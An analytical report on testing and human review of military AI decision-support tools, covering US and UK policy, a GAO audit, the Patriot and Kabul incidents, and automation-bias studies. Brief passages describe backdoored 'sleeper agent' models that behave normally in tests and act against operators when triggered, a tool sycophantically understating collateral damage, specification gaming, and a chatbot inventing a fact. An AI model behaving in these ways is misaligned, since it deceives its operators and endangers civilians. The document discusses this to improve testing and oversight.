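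This account comes from The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, which summarises a CNN report based on four unnamed sources. According to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*, CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. One source said the AI-written report had "almost started a war". That claim is hard to assess, but boarding the ship would very likely have caused a serious diplomatic dispute.

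The chatbot invented a fact, and people who reacted reasonably to it caused the escalation. A war-game score would have missed the problem because the chatbot chose no action. Checking its answer against the cargo manifest might have caught the error, but checking single answers would have found nothing wrong with GPT-5.2's moves on turns 17 and 18. Testing an adviser for escalation therefore requires both war-game scoring and checks of single answers.

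A more direct experiment would give one group of officers a model's advice throughout a long simulated crisis and another group the advice of human staff. Researchers could then compare how the crises ended, how often officers rejected advice, and whether they noticed when a series of reasonable steps was heading towards war. Finding a difference in rare outcomes such as nuclear use would take many games, but differences in the overall level of force should appear in fewer.

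## How armed forces test decision-support software

Most published tests of military software are tactical evaluations. These cover much less than an exercise in which officers took a model's advice throughout a simulated crisis, because that exercise would test the officers and their procedures as well as the model.

### Four levels of testing

Armed forces can test a system at four levels: the model, the whole pipeline with its users, the mission, and the wider effects on civilians, allies and escalation. The table applies these levels to an invented tool that scans drone images for rocket launchers, looks up each location in a site database and gives staff a ranked list.

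| Level | What testers would measure | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Launchers found, false alarms, and whether detections scored 0.8 are right 80% of the time, in each terrain and season | Outdated database records; staff who approve whatever is at the top of the list |
| Pipeline with users | Share of planted errors that staff approve, with and without the tool; time per target | Errors nobody thought to plant; whether destroying these launchers helps |
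| Mission | Fall in rocket fire; friendly losses | Civilian deaths, which don't lower the score; the opponent's later response |
| Wider effects | Civilians killed, allies' willingness to share bases and intelligence, the opponent's reactions over many moves | Which step caused the harm; rare or slow effects |

Model tests are the cheapest to run and repeat, and Project Maven's published accuracy figures come from tests of this kind. Such tests are a poor defence against tampering. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn in *AI Decision Support Systems* of "sleeper agents", models that someone has altered to behave normally in testing and act against their operators when a trigger appears. An ordinary set of test images wouldn't contain the trigger.

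A pipeline test puts the tool in front of the kind of staff who would use it, working at a realistic pace. Some faults appear only under these conditions, including sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to tell users what they want to hear. Rosen and Anderson-Samways suggest that a tool might understate collateral damage when an accurate estimate would complicate the mission. A tester with no stake in the answer might never see this. The Air Force's DASH trials came close to being a pipeline test, but the Air Force published no figure for the quality of plans after people had corrected them.

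A tool can also do well in a pipeline test for the wrong reason. If developers reward the launcher tool for nominations that staff later confirm, it may come to favour old launchers parked in the open, which are easy to confirm, over the hidden ones that do most of the firing. The confirmation rate would be high, and testers would need a mission test to learn that rocket fire had hardly fallen. Researchers call this specification gaming, in which a system meets the stated measure without serving its purpose. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give a similar example.

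The mission score leaves out wider effects such as civilian deaths. If rocket fire falls by 80% because the force bombed every shed large enough to hide a launcher, the score is the same whether the sheds were empty or full of families. To measure the wider effects, investigators would have to count the dead on the ground, ask allied governments about their cooperation, and play out the opponent's reactions over many turns, as researchers have done with language models in simulated crises. Even with an accurate count of the dead, testers still need the lower levels of testing to find which step failed, because the detector may have mislabelled a truck or a commander may have known the risk and accepted it.

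A pipeline test that planted outdated records among the sites might have exposed the weakness in the database before the Minab strike. A test of an image model would not have covered the database.

### Fewer trials at the higher levels

Testers can run the fewest trials at the levels where the worst failures appear. If a tool makes no errors in $n$ independent trials, the highest error rate $p$ still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

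$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{which gives} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Testers need about 3,000 trials without an error to show that fewer than one target in 1,000 is wrong. A computer can process 3,000 images in an afternoon, but a targeting staff that reviews 30 sites a day would need 100 days. A field exercise with 50 targets and no errors rules out only error rates above about 6%, so a tool that passes could still put up to about 60 wrong sites on a list of 1,000. Testers cannot use repeated trials to measure how often an ally withdraws from a war, because they cannot repeat the war.

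Planting errors makes a pipeline test more efficient. In an invented example, testers plant 50 outdated records among 500 sites, and staff approve ten of the 50, a survival rate of 20%. If 2% of the records in the real database are outdated, staff would wrongly approve about four of every 1,000 sites they review for this reason. Testers would need a separate audit of the database to estimate the 2%, and the planted records would have to be about as hard to spot as real outdated ones.

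Older ways of judging whether equipment is ready don't account well for context failures in AI models. The Pentagon uses technology readiness levels, which run from 1 (basic principles observed) to 9 (system proven in its operational environment). Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, point out that an AI model could reach level 7, a prototype demonstrated in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They add that an AI system may need to be tested on thousands of simulated cases, whereas a physical system needs few test conditions.

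They propose five criteria instead, and a system would have to reach a minimum standard in each:

- alignment with commanders' goals, ethical limits and rules of engagement
- test evidence that justifies confidence in the system
- governance, including monitoring after fielding
- suitable data
- trained users with clear procedures

Separate minimums are a good idea because they prevent a high detection score from compensating for untrained staff. The minimum for alignment is the hardest to apply. Browne and Bailey concede that how much alignment is enough is partly a value judgement, and that testing can't rule out misbehaviour in unprecedented situations. They also warn that a model ready when fielded can become unready after retraining or as its performance drifts. The same should be true when someone connects a new database, even if the model hasn't changed.

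### Directive 3000.09 and decision support

The best-known US rule in this area is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and senior officials must review some of them before development and before fielding. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) quotes the directive's central requirement, that these weapons be designed to let people "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

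Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the directive doesn't cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They say such software affects human judgement, even when it only advises, because it narrows the choices before a person sees them. Policymakers have given these tools little attention, they argue, on the presumption that advice leaves human judgement intact.

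The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that point out potential targets to an operator or rank selected targets. Software that does this seems to fall under the directive when it is part of a weapon, but not when it runs in a headquarters and an officer passes its list to the crew. Headquarters tools outside the directive don't face its reviews, but general acquisition rules still require testing for many of them.

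Extending the directive to decision support would be awkward, though. Testers can approve a missile with a fairly fixed design, but a headquarters platform may receive a new model or data feed at any time. Decision support also includes maps and supply spreadsheets, and a rule covering all of it would overwhelm testers with harmless software. It would probably make sense to start with tools that nominate targets or draft attacks. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to require a named person who is accountable for each engagement, logs that make outputs auditable, and a legal review of the software as a "means or method of warfare". Separately, they propose simulated ranges that put systems under time pressure and in situations prone to escalation. These tests would cover the pipeline and some of the wider effects.

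President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, dated 5 June 2026, gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required annual reviews afterwards. No news outlet seems to have reported a new version, although the Pentagon may have issued one quietly. According to AP, the update is supposed to ensure "the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command". That wording is broad enough to cover decision support but doesn't require the update to address it.

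The memorandum also replaced an earlier national-security memorandum on AI and its guidance. Edwards reports in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (2026) that new policies on AI in national-security systems were due within 90 days, and that agencies must plan for an AI test range. A range could be valuable for testing pipelines if it includes real staff and flawed databases, but using it just to run models faster on clean data would add little.

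The Pentagon has quietly revised its targeting doctrine, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Officials approved the unpublished text in April 2026. It envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas a person now starts each action. It has new content on reducing civilian harm and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI, but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If the practice does change, a decision-support tool could become part of an autonomous weapon, and the tests it passed for its original role would no longer be enough.

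### The GAO review of October 2026

The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and six "Responsible AI" tenets in 2021, which include verification and real-time monitoring. They apply to decision support as well as weapons, but they are weaker than the directive. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, Alissa Czyz, who directed a review of them for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the tenets as a memo and "not a department instruction".

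Her team's review, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, came out on 14 October 2026. In February the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI across the department. The auditors surveyed ten of its services and agencies about ten selected projects, including tools that identify targets automatically, process surveillance and support tactical decisions. The main numbers appear in KJZZ's report and in Military Times:

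| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Projects whose teams had identified risks in operational use | 6 of 10 |
| Officials who didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment | 3 of 10 |
| Officials who said project requirements weren't aligned with the tenets | 4 of 10 |
| Planned Responsible AI actions still incomplete in April 2026 | 29 of 64 |
| Filled posts in the Responsible AI Division in February 2026 | 3 of 10 |

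A team that looks for risks will usually find some, so the six projects in the top row may be less worrying than the other four, depending on whether those four teams looked. As Czyz noted, some projects were also at an early stage, and their teams may not yet have planned their monitoring.

The three officials who didn't know about monitoring are more troubling. A force that doesn't monitor a fielded tool will probably learn about distribution shift from an accident. How common this is can't be estimated from this survey, because the auditors selected the projects. Even in a random sample of ten, three such answers would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The officials had also helped build the projects, so they may have described their own work generously. Still, most reported taking at least initial steps to apply the tenets.

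The 64 actions come from a plan that the Pentagon published in 2022, and 45% of them were incomplete four years later. That percentage is at best a rough measure of how much of the plan remained unfinished, because a missing training course and a missing test method each count as one action.

The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which supports responsible AI work across the department, received authority for ten posts in 2023. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the division's parent office, which had reported directly to the deputy secretary, under the research and engineering chief. Officials told auditors that they were unlikely to fill the division's vacancies during the restructuring. The services carry out most of the work, but the division's three staff run the council where the services compare problems. The council didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told auditors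 that other priorities, including guidance on generative AI, had got in the way. According to Military Times, four services or agencies had implementation problems during that period that more collaboration might have eased.

The Pentagon accepted both of the auditors' recommendations, which were to give the council a charter and to address the shortage of staff. It had not carried them out by 22 October, only eight days after publication. Congress has separately ordered a standard framework for assessing AI models, which a new Pentagon team is supposed to develop.

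### Speed and the operational test office

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 gives priority to speed. According to GAO, the strategy sets new timelines, calls for an "AI first" force and requires the department to measure how new AI capabilities affect the mission. This requirement could improve testing, because measuring mission effects goes beyond accuracy scores. It could also encourage the mistake in the bombed-sheds example, if units report the fall in rocket fire and nobody has to report who was inside the sheds.

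The strategy also redefines Responsible AI to mean using models without supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military use. This determines who may forbid a use, but a lawful, unrestricted tool can still misidentify a building.

In a speech that month, Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", KJZZ reports. He may be right for some tools. A supply planner that sometimes orders too many tyres is better than one that arrives late. For a tool that nominates targets, the comparison depends on how often it is wrong and who gets hurt, which testing is supposed to show.

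The Pentagon had already reduced its independent testing staff. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to check whether major systems work in realistic conditions with ordinary users. This testing corresponds roughly to the pipeline and mission levels. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive, about half its previous staff, and to stop using contractors. He said this would remove duplicated work.

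The cut's effect on decision support is hard to judge. The services run most operational tests themselves, while the office oversees selected programmes and reports to Congress, so the cut reduces outside scrutiny more directly than it reduces the number of tests. Scrutiny matters most when the people running a test also want the product, as seems to have been the case in the Air Force's planning trials.

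### Britain's JSP 936

The UK Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. The policy applies to AI throughout British defence, including tools that are not part of a weapon. It requires senior officers responsible for AI ethics, an ethical risk assessment for each project, and more senior approval as those risks rise. It covers a system's whole life, so a team's duties continue after the system is fielded.

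A target-ranking tool in a British headquarters falls under the Ministry of Defence's main AI policy from the start. An equivalent American tool falls outside Directive 3000.09, so its developers follow the tenets and do whatever testing the acquisition rules require. The British approach avoids the odd boundary between software in a launcher and software in a headquarters, and should make it easier to identify who had to ask about monitoring.

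JSP 936 is an internal policy that the UK Ministry of Defence largely applies to itself, and there seems to be little public evidence of how well it works. Because the policy is broad, a team that describes its risks carefully but tests only the image model could satisfy much of the process and still miss an outdated record. The UK would need to publish results from tests with real users before anyone could say that its tools are safer than American ones.

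### Would it be better to field early and learn from use?

Delaying a tool also leads to deaths if the tool would have helped staff notice a school or stop a rocket attack. Real use reveals faults that test designers did not foresee, and opponents change their methods while testers in a slow programme are still preparing for the old ones.

Hegseth has made this argument for other kinds of equipment. A memo on counter-drone systems, which he signed on 28 September 2026, tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use and provides for interim approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The case for such a rule is strong when a base is under drone attack. The Pentagon plans to test autonomous systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat, as Military Times'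 *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports. The leaders of that effort wrote in October that "combat performance" would help determine which systems to expand and which to cut, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*.

Combat gives much poorer feedback on decision-support software than on weapons such as counter-drone guns. A gun's failure is obvious to everyone at the base because the drone gets through. But if a targeting tool wrongly nominates a furniture workshop, the damage report may still record a success because the bomb destroyed the workshop.

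The memo also tells approvers to reuse test results from other services. Reuse saves time when the threat and the use are the same, but an image model would need fresh tests in new terrain.

The harm from fielding an untested tool depends on how quickly people notice its failures, as an invented example shows. Suppose mistaken strikes kill ten civilians a month. A new tool has a 70% chance of reducing that to eight and a 30% chance of raising it to 16, and a reliable six-month test would show which. Waiting for the test results in an average of $0.7 \times 2 \times 6 = 8.4$ deaths that the tool would have prevented. Fielding the tool at once causes an average of $0.3 \times 6 \times D = 1.8D$ additional deaths, where $D$ is the number of months it would take to recognize and withdraw a bad tool.

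Fielding at once and testing first lose the same number of lives when $D$ is about 4.7 months. If the force would notice within a month, fielding at once is clearly better, with 1.8 lives lost against 8.4. If noticing takes a year, fielding at once loses 21.6 lives and testing first is better. An unreliable test would strengthen the case for early fielding, so these figures don't justify waiting for a test that only scores images.

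In practice, $D$ could be very long. Gaps in the record of the al-Qaim strike and in the damage assessment at Minab suggest that US forces don't always collect the basic facts, even after a prominent strike. The Pentagon has also cut most of the civilian-harm staff who might have collected them. The armed forces may keep better records in secret.

Officials at four agencies, including the Defense Department, told GAO that their policies did not require them to collect lessons learned from AI purchases. Those lessons concern matters such as contract terms and testing requirements, not the results of strikes. Still, a department that doesn't have to record what it learns from its contracts will probably also be slow to learn from a war.

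*Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) describes a letter from Democratic lawmakers who fear that putting AI adoption ahead of governance may have led to faulty operations. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a proposal for new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. Contractors could report faults in their models, but they would presumably know little about who died in a strike unless the military told them.

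Testing doesn't always slow a tool's adoption. The Pentagon's 2022 plan says that responsible practices speed it up, because users hesitate to rely on software they don't trust. Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". This is plausible when staff can refuse to use a tool, but less convincing when a commander has ordered them to use it and the target quota was set on the assumption that they will.

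A version of early fielding could work for decision support if the Pentagon adapted the time-limited approvals in the counter-drone memo. Each approval would expire after, say, three months unless the unit had logged what the tool contributed to every strike and investigators from outside the unit had established who died in a random sample of those strikes. That would put an upper limit on $D$ if the investigators could reach the sites or find other reliable evidence.

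## Human review as a check on machine output

Armed forces usually rely on the person who approves a tool's output to catch the mistakes that remain after testing. At a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

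To catch a machine's error and prevent anyone from acting on it, a reviewer needs information that the machine did not use, enough time to use it, and the authority to stop the process. The information can be ordinary background knowledge. For example, an analyst who looks at the same photograph as the software may recognise a playground. But someone who only rereads the record behind a label, as reviewers may have done before the Minab strike, can confirm little more than that the label matches the record.

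Devitt (2022) similarly holds that people are morally to blame only if they know the situation, are able to intervene and are free to decide. Devitt argues that armed forces risk putting conscientious soldiers in positions where these conditions don't hold, and that society is then likely to punish them for the result. If so, reviewers could be blamed for machine errors they had no way to catch.

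### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot air-defence system's software followed criteria programmed by people, so its failures in 2003 were not failures of machine learning. But its crews, like people who review machine-learning output, had to judge a machine's classification under pressure. In a first-hand account published by CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, a psychologist describes the Patriot as one of the first US tactical systems able to use lethal force with little human oversight.

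During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado and later a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Between those incidents, a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16 but did not shoot it down, according to SpaceNews' *Congress Wants More Details on Missile Defense Work*. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reports that a US aircraft's crew mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it, probably in the same encounter.

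The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, which a Patriot battery shot down over Kuwait on 22 March. The Tornado was descending towards its base when the Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria for that label were broad enough to cover many missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado's descent met them. The Patriot crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them. They sent the coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply and fired.

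Checking for an identification reply added almost nothing, because the lack of a reply was already one of the software's criteria. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded it. A power failure might have prevented that reply too. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

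The crew had about a minute to decide. The board expected that the software would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, so waiting would probably have given the crew new information. But waiting could also have killed them if the target had been a real missile. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. They had the authority to hold fire, but it was of little use without better information or more time.

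Trusting the system would have been sensible in a war with more enemy missiles and far fewer friendly flights. The Defense Science Board contrasts nine engagements of ballistic missiles with some 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. If the software recognised all nine missiles and mislabelled one friendly flight in 10,000, it would raise about four false alarms, and 31% of its alarms would be false. With 90 missiles and only 1,000 friendly flights, the same software would raise one false alarm for every 900 correct ones. The base rate matters here, as it does with Lavender, and the crew's training seems to have been based on the assumption that real threats would be common.

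The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that a 2003 Army briefing had also urged crews to run the system manually. The Patriot's defence against missiles worked, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. But crews with more control might have reacted more slowly and let one through.

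More control also wouldn't have given the missile crew that attacked the Tornado any new information. The British commander who reviewed the inquiry asked for an identification check on every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of equipment failure. Those measures seem at least as useful as a more sceptical crew, because they reveal the fault while there is still time to act on it.

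### The Kabul strike of August 2021

Extra time doesn't help much if reviewers spend it confirming what they already believe, as a mistaken US drone strike in Kabul shows. The strike, on 29 August 2021, killed Zemerai Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a bomber had killed 13 US troops and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport. The published findings on the strike don't mention a machine recommendation.

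Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had been directly involved. His full report is classified, but *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a Department of Defense fact sheet, says he found no violation of the law of war. He blamed execution errors, confirmation bias (the habit of reading ambiguous information as support for an existing belief) and communication breakdowns.

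The strike cell, a team in Qatar, was looking for a white Toyota Corolla that it expected Islamic State to use in an attack. It followed Ahmadi's white Corolla for about eight hours. He stopped at a suspected Islamic State location, and the cell saw a computer bag change hands. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that this looked ominous because the airport bombing had involved a computer bag. In Said's view, the intelligence was probably sound and the mistake was connecting it to this car and house. Nobody ever found the Corolla that the attackers were supposed to be using, according to Stars and Stripes (2021).

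Analysts can mistake a series of harmless details for grounds for a strike. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the car has a 10% chance of belonging to an attacker, or odds of 1 to 9. The analysts then see five events, such as a bag changing hands or a stop at a house, that an attacker and an aid worker are equally likely to produce. The probability should stay at 10%. If the analysts treat each event as twice as likely for an attacker, the odds rise by a factor of $2^5 = 32$, to 32 to 9, or a probability of 78%. Watching for longer makes the error worse because the analysts see more such events.

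The cell had much more time than the Patriot crew, but it was tracking several vehicles at once. The teams operating the surveillance platforms could add context only through a secure chat. An official quoted in Baldor's *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* said better communication might have raised more doubts but might not have prevented the strike. The cell missed a child who was visible in the video on its screens two minutes before launch. Said called the child "100% not obvious" and said that one had to be looking hard to notice.

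After the strike, officials still believed that the car had carried bombs and at first took secondary explosions as proof, but later analysis suggested that propane tanks had caused them. Central Command released 66 redacted pages of its own investigation in response to a freedom-of-information request. A lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented the family, said the pages showed that personnel "saw what they wanted to see", according to the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*. In Said's more lenient view, the cell's conclusions were "not unreasonable" given what it knew. Outsiders can't easily settle this disagreement, since the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the August 29, 2021, Strike in Kabul, Afghanistan* (2022) is also classified.

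Devitt's worry about scapegoats didn't come true in this case. *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (Roll Call, 2021) quotes Said describing "an aggregate process breakdown, in which many people are involved". The Pentagon disciplined nobody, according to *No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians* (Baldor, 2021).

### How often do people give way to advice?

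Automation bias means trusting a machine too much, which is a different error from the Kabul analysts' overconfidence in their own theory. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) measured how people respond to a machine's advice in an imagined military task. About 9,000 adults in nine countries each had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten pictures of aircraft as friendly or hostile. After most answers, they received a recommendation from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their minds. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and randomly made the advice right or wrong.

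Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study changed 23% of their answers after receiving advice. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25%, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. People were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch answers after AI advice when the pictures were harder, and 1.7 points more likely when the AI was described as thoroughly tested. These effects are small, and knowing someone's background in AI would barely help predict whether they changed their answer on a given picture.

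The 23% figure probably understates how readily people deferred to the advice. If the advice was wrong at random half the time, it contradicted about half of all first answers, regardless of their accuracy. Assuming that people changed their answers only when the advice contradicted them, they did so in about 46% of disagreements.

But deferring to the adviser isn't always a mistake. The main measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. A participant who was guessing and believed the adviser had been thoroughly tested had good reason to switch.

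Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, repeated the task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Cadets changed 14% of their answers, and the comparison group changed 23%. The paper also gives lower rates of 6.5% and 11.6%, perhaps for a narrower measure, but the ratio is similar. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust in the machine was better calibrated, and suggest that military education may be one reason.

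The cadets were also better at the task, so they had less need of advice. In practice rounds without time pressure, they identified 77% of aircraft correctly, while the comparison group identified 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The cadets also took the test three years after the comparison group, more of them were men, and more had studied science or engineering. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of military training.

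Nor does a low switching rate prove good judgement. Suppose that a cadet is right 77% of the time and an adviser 90% of the time, with independent errors. When they disagree on a two-way choice, the chance that the cadet is right is

$$\frac{0.77 \times 0.10}{0.77 \times 0.10 + 0.23 \times 0.90} \approx 0.27$$

so the cadet should usually switch. There is better evidence for calibration in the cadets' response to the adviser's description. They were sensitive to how well tested it was supposed to be, whereas the comparison group switched at almost the same rate for a tested and an untested adviser.

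The cadets will become officers, but none of them had to choose a real target. They earned 0.1% of the points in a course for completing the survey. Real danger might make people check the machine's output more carefully, or it might make them more willing to accept it.

An experiment with unreliable advice is also weak evidence of how people will use a tool that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. This makes sense, since someone who has checked 500 correct outputs has little reason to expect a fault in the next one.

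A more accurate tool can be the better choice even if reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. If a tool is wrong in 1% of cases and reviewers catch 20% of its errors, eight errors per 1,000 cases get through. If it is wrong in 5% of cases and reviewers catch 60% of its errors, 20 get through. But a commander who buys the more accurate tool shouldn't expect reviewers to be as alert as before.

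Automation bias can also lead people to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Researchers call this an error of omission, and following wrong advice an error of commission. Both aircraft experiments gave people advice they could follow, so they don't measure what happens when staff expect a warning that never comes. Before the Minab strike, some Central Command personnel reportedly expected such a warning from Maven.

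### Rejecting good advice

People also reject machine advice they should take, which researchers call algorithm aversion. According to Kahn and colleagues, this happened on the USS *Vincennes*, the warship that shot down Iran Air 655. Its combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, they write, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead. The confusing display may help explain this, because a crew is more likely to dismiss a correct output that is hard to read.

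Horowitz and Kahn cite research finding that people often distrust a machine after seeing it fail, even if it is usually reliable. Self-confident people may reject good advice from a machine, while people who doubt themselves may blame themselves for a poor system's mistakes and keep relying on it. A targeting staff could include both kinds, so a general warning to trust the software less would help some of them and lead others to make worse decisions.

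Reviewers can cause civilian deaths by trusting a tool too much when it labels a building a barracks, or too little when it labels the building a school. A review procedure could therefore require more evidence to overrule a warning about civilians than to overrule a nomination for attack. Commanders would have to accept that this would spare some real military targets.

Explanations don't reliably help with either fault. Kahn and colleagues note that overly simple or hard-to-follow explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. Suppose a tool nominates a building with the explanation "it is listed as a barracks and vehicles visit it daily". This may be true and sound convincing, but it repeats the tool's evidence without showing whether the listing is current. An explanation that gave the date of the listing and linked to a recent photograph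 would be more useful because the reviewer could check it.

### Four ways to organise a review

| Design | What it adds | Main weakness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent second look | Another source of information | Both reviewers may rely on the same record | Research on automation bias supports independent checking; the Tornado inquiry thought a wider view would have helped |
| Reviewer assigned to argue against the strike | Other explanations of the same evidence | Colleagues can ignore a routine objection | Said recommended it after investigating one strike |
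| Judgement before seeing the machine's answer | An opinion that the machine has not influenced | Takes time; people may cling to a wrong first answer | Both aircraft experiments used this order throughout, so they can't show its effect |
| Limit on cases per hour | Time | Creates a queue | Harder pictures raised switching slightly, but the experiments didn't vary the caseload |

An independent second look has the best support of the four. Kahn and colleagues, citing work by Romeo and Conti, say that the most effective measures against automation bias make people engage critically with an output and verify it independently. That research covers automation bias in general, so how much a second look helps in targeting is still uncertain. A second reviewer who uses the same archive as the first probably adds much less than one with fresh imagery, because both reviewers would be exposed to the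 same errors in the archive.

Said proposed placing a "red team" in the strike cell to play devil's advocate on how the cell interprets intelligence, according to CBS News. When the cell saw the computer bag, for example, the red team would have asked how often an innocent driver handles one. In the invented calculation, the probability would then have stayed at 10%. Said also recommended better checks for civilians. The red team might have found the child in the video, because searching for reasons not to strike is different from watching a suspect.

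Said meant these changes for quick defensive strikes in cities, not for operations that gather intelligence over several days. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved improvements to strike procedures in December 2021, but public accounts don't make clear how many cells gained a dissenter or how well this worked. In May 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general found that later reductions in civilian-harm work had left the United States unable to protect civilians adequately in conflict zones, The Intercept (2026) reports.

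A dissenter also needs the power to pause a strike, or the rest of the team can hear the objection and carry on. That power will delay some sound strikes. Suppose that five of 100 proposed strikes are mistaken, and that the dissenter pauses 60% of the mistaken ones and 10% of the others. The team avoids three mistakes but delays nine or ten sound strikes. Commanders had reason to fear such a delay three days after the bombing at Kabul airport. Delaying a strike on a building that nobody has visited in weeks would usually be much less risky.

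Asking reviewers to judge before they see the machine's answer might reduce its influence. Both aircraft experiments used this order for every participant, so without a second group that saw the advice first, they could not test whether the order matters. Participants still changed many of their answers after seeing the advice, so judging first does not eliminate the machine's influence. Recording the first judgement does preserve what the reviewer thought before the machine could affect it.

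In a case like the Kabul strike, a reviewer would need to work without knowing the team's theory, rather than without seeing a machine's output. Someone who had not heard that the car was suspicious could watch the footage and describe what the driver was doing. This reviewer couldn't decide whether to strike, because a real attacker might also look ordinary. But if the reviewer described a man delivering water, the strike cell would have to explain why it saw something else.

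Blind reviews can also be used to estimate how many errors all the reviewers missed. Suppose two people separately review a list of sites. The first correctly flags 30 outdated records and the second 24, with 18 in common. The second reviewer therefore found 60% of the records the first one flagged. If they worked independently, the second reviewer's 24 records are also about 60% of all the outdated records, so the total is about 40. Together they flagged 36, so about four remain. The estimate would be too low if both missed the same records because they relied on a shared source, and the overlap could not be used for the estimate if either reviewer could see the other's flags.

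The case for a limit on cases is easiest to see at the extremes, such as the 20-second checks that an Israeli officer described in Gaza. The hard part is choosing a limit and deciding what happens to the cases that exceed it. In the simplest model of a queue, with random arrivals and random review times, a case takes on average

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

from arrival to decision, where $\mu$ is the number of cases a reviewer can handle per hour and $\lambda$ the number that arrive. A reviewer who needs ten minutes per case can handle six an hour. If five arrive each hour, the average case takes one hour, and if 5.5 arrive, it takes two. A staff that runs close to its capacity will therefore face long queues and strong pressure to hurry, even though on paper it has enough people.

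A limit also works only if unreviewed targets stay off the strike list. If software nominates 12 targets an hour and the reviewer handles six, 48 are waiting after an eight-hour shift. A commander who can approve those 48 without review will be tempted to do so when time is short. The commander could instead add reviewers or have the software nominate fewer targets, though the second option would give up some of the speed the force bought the software for.

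## Automated checks for stale data and misfit with the situation

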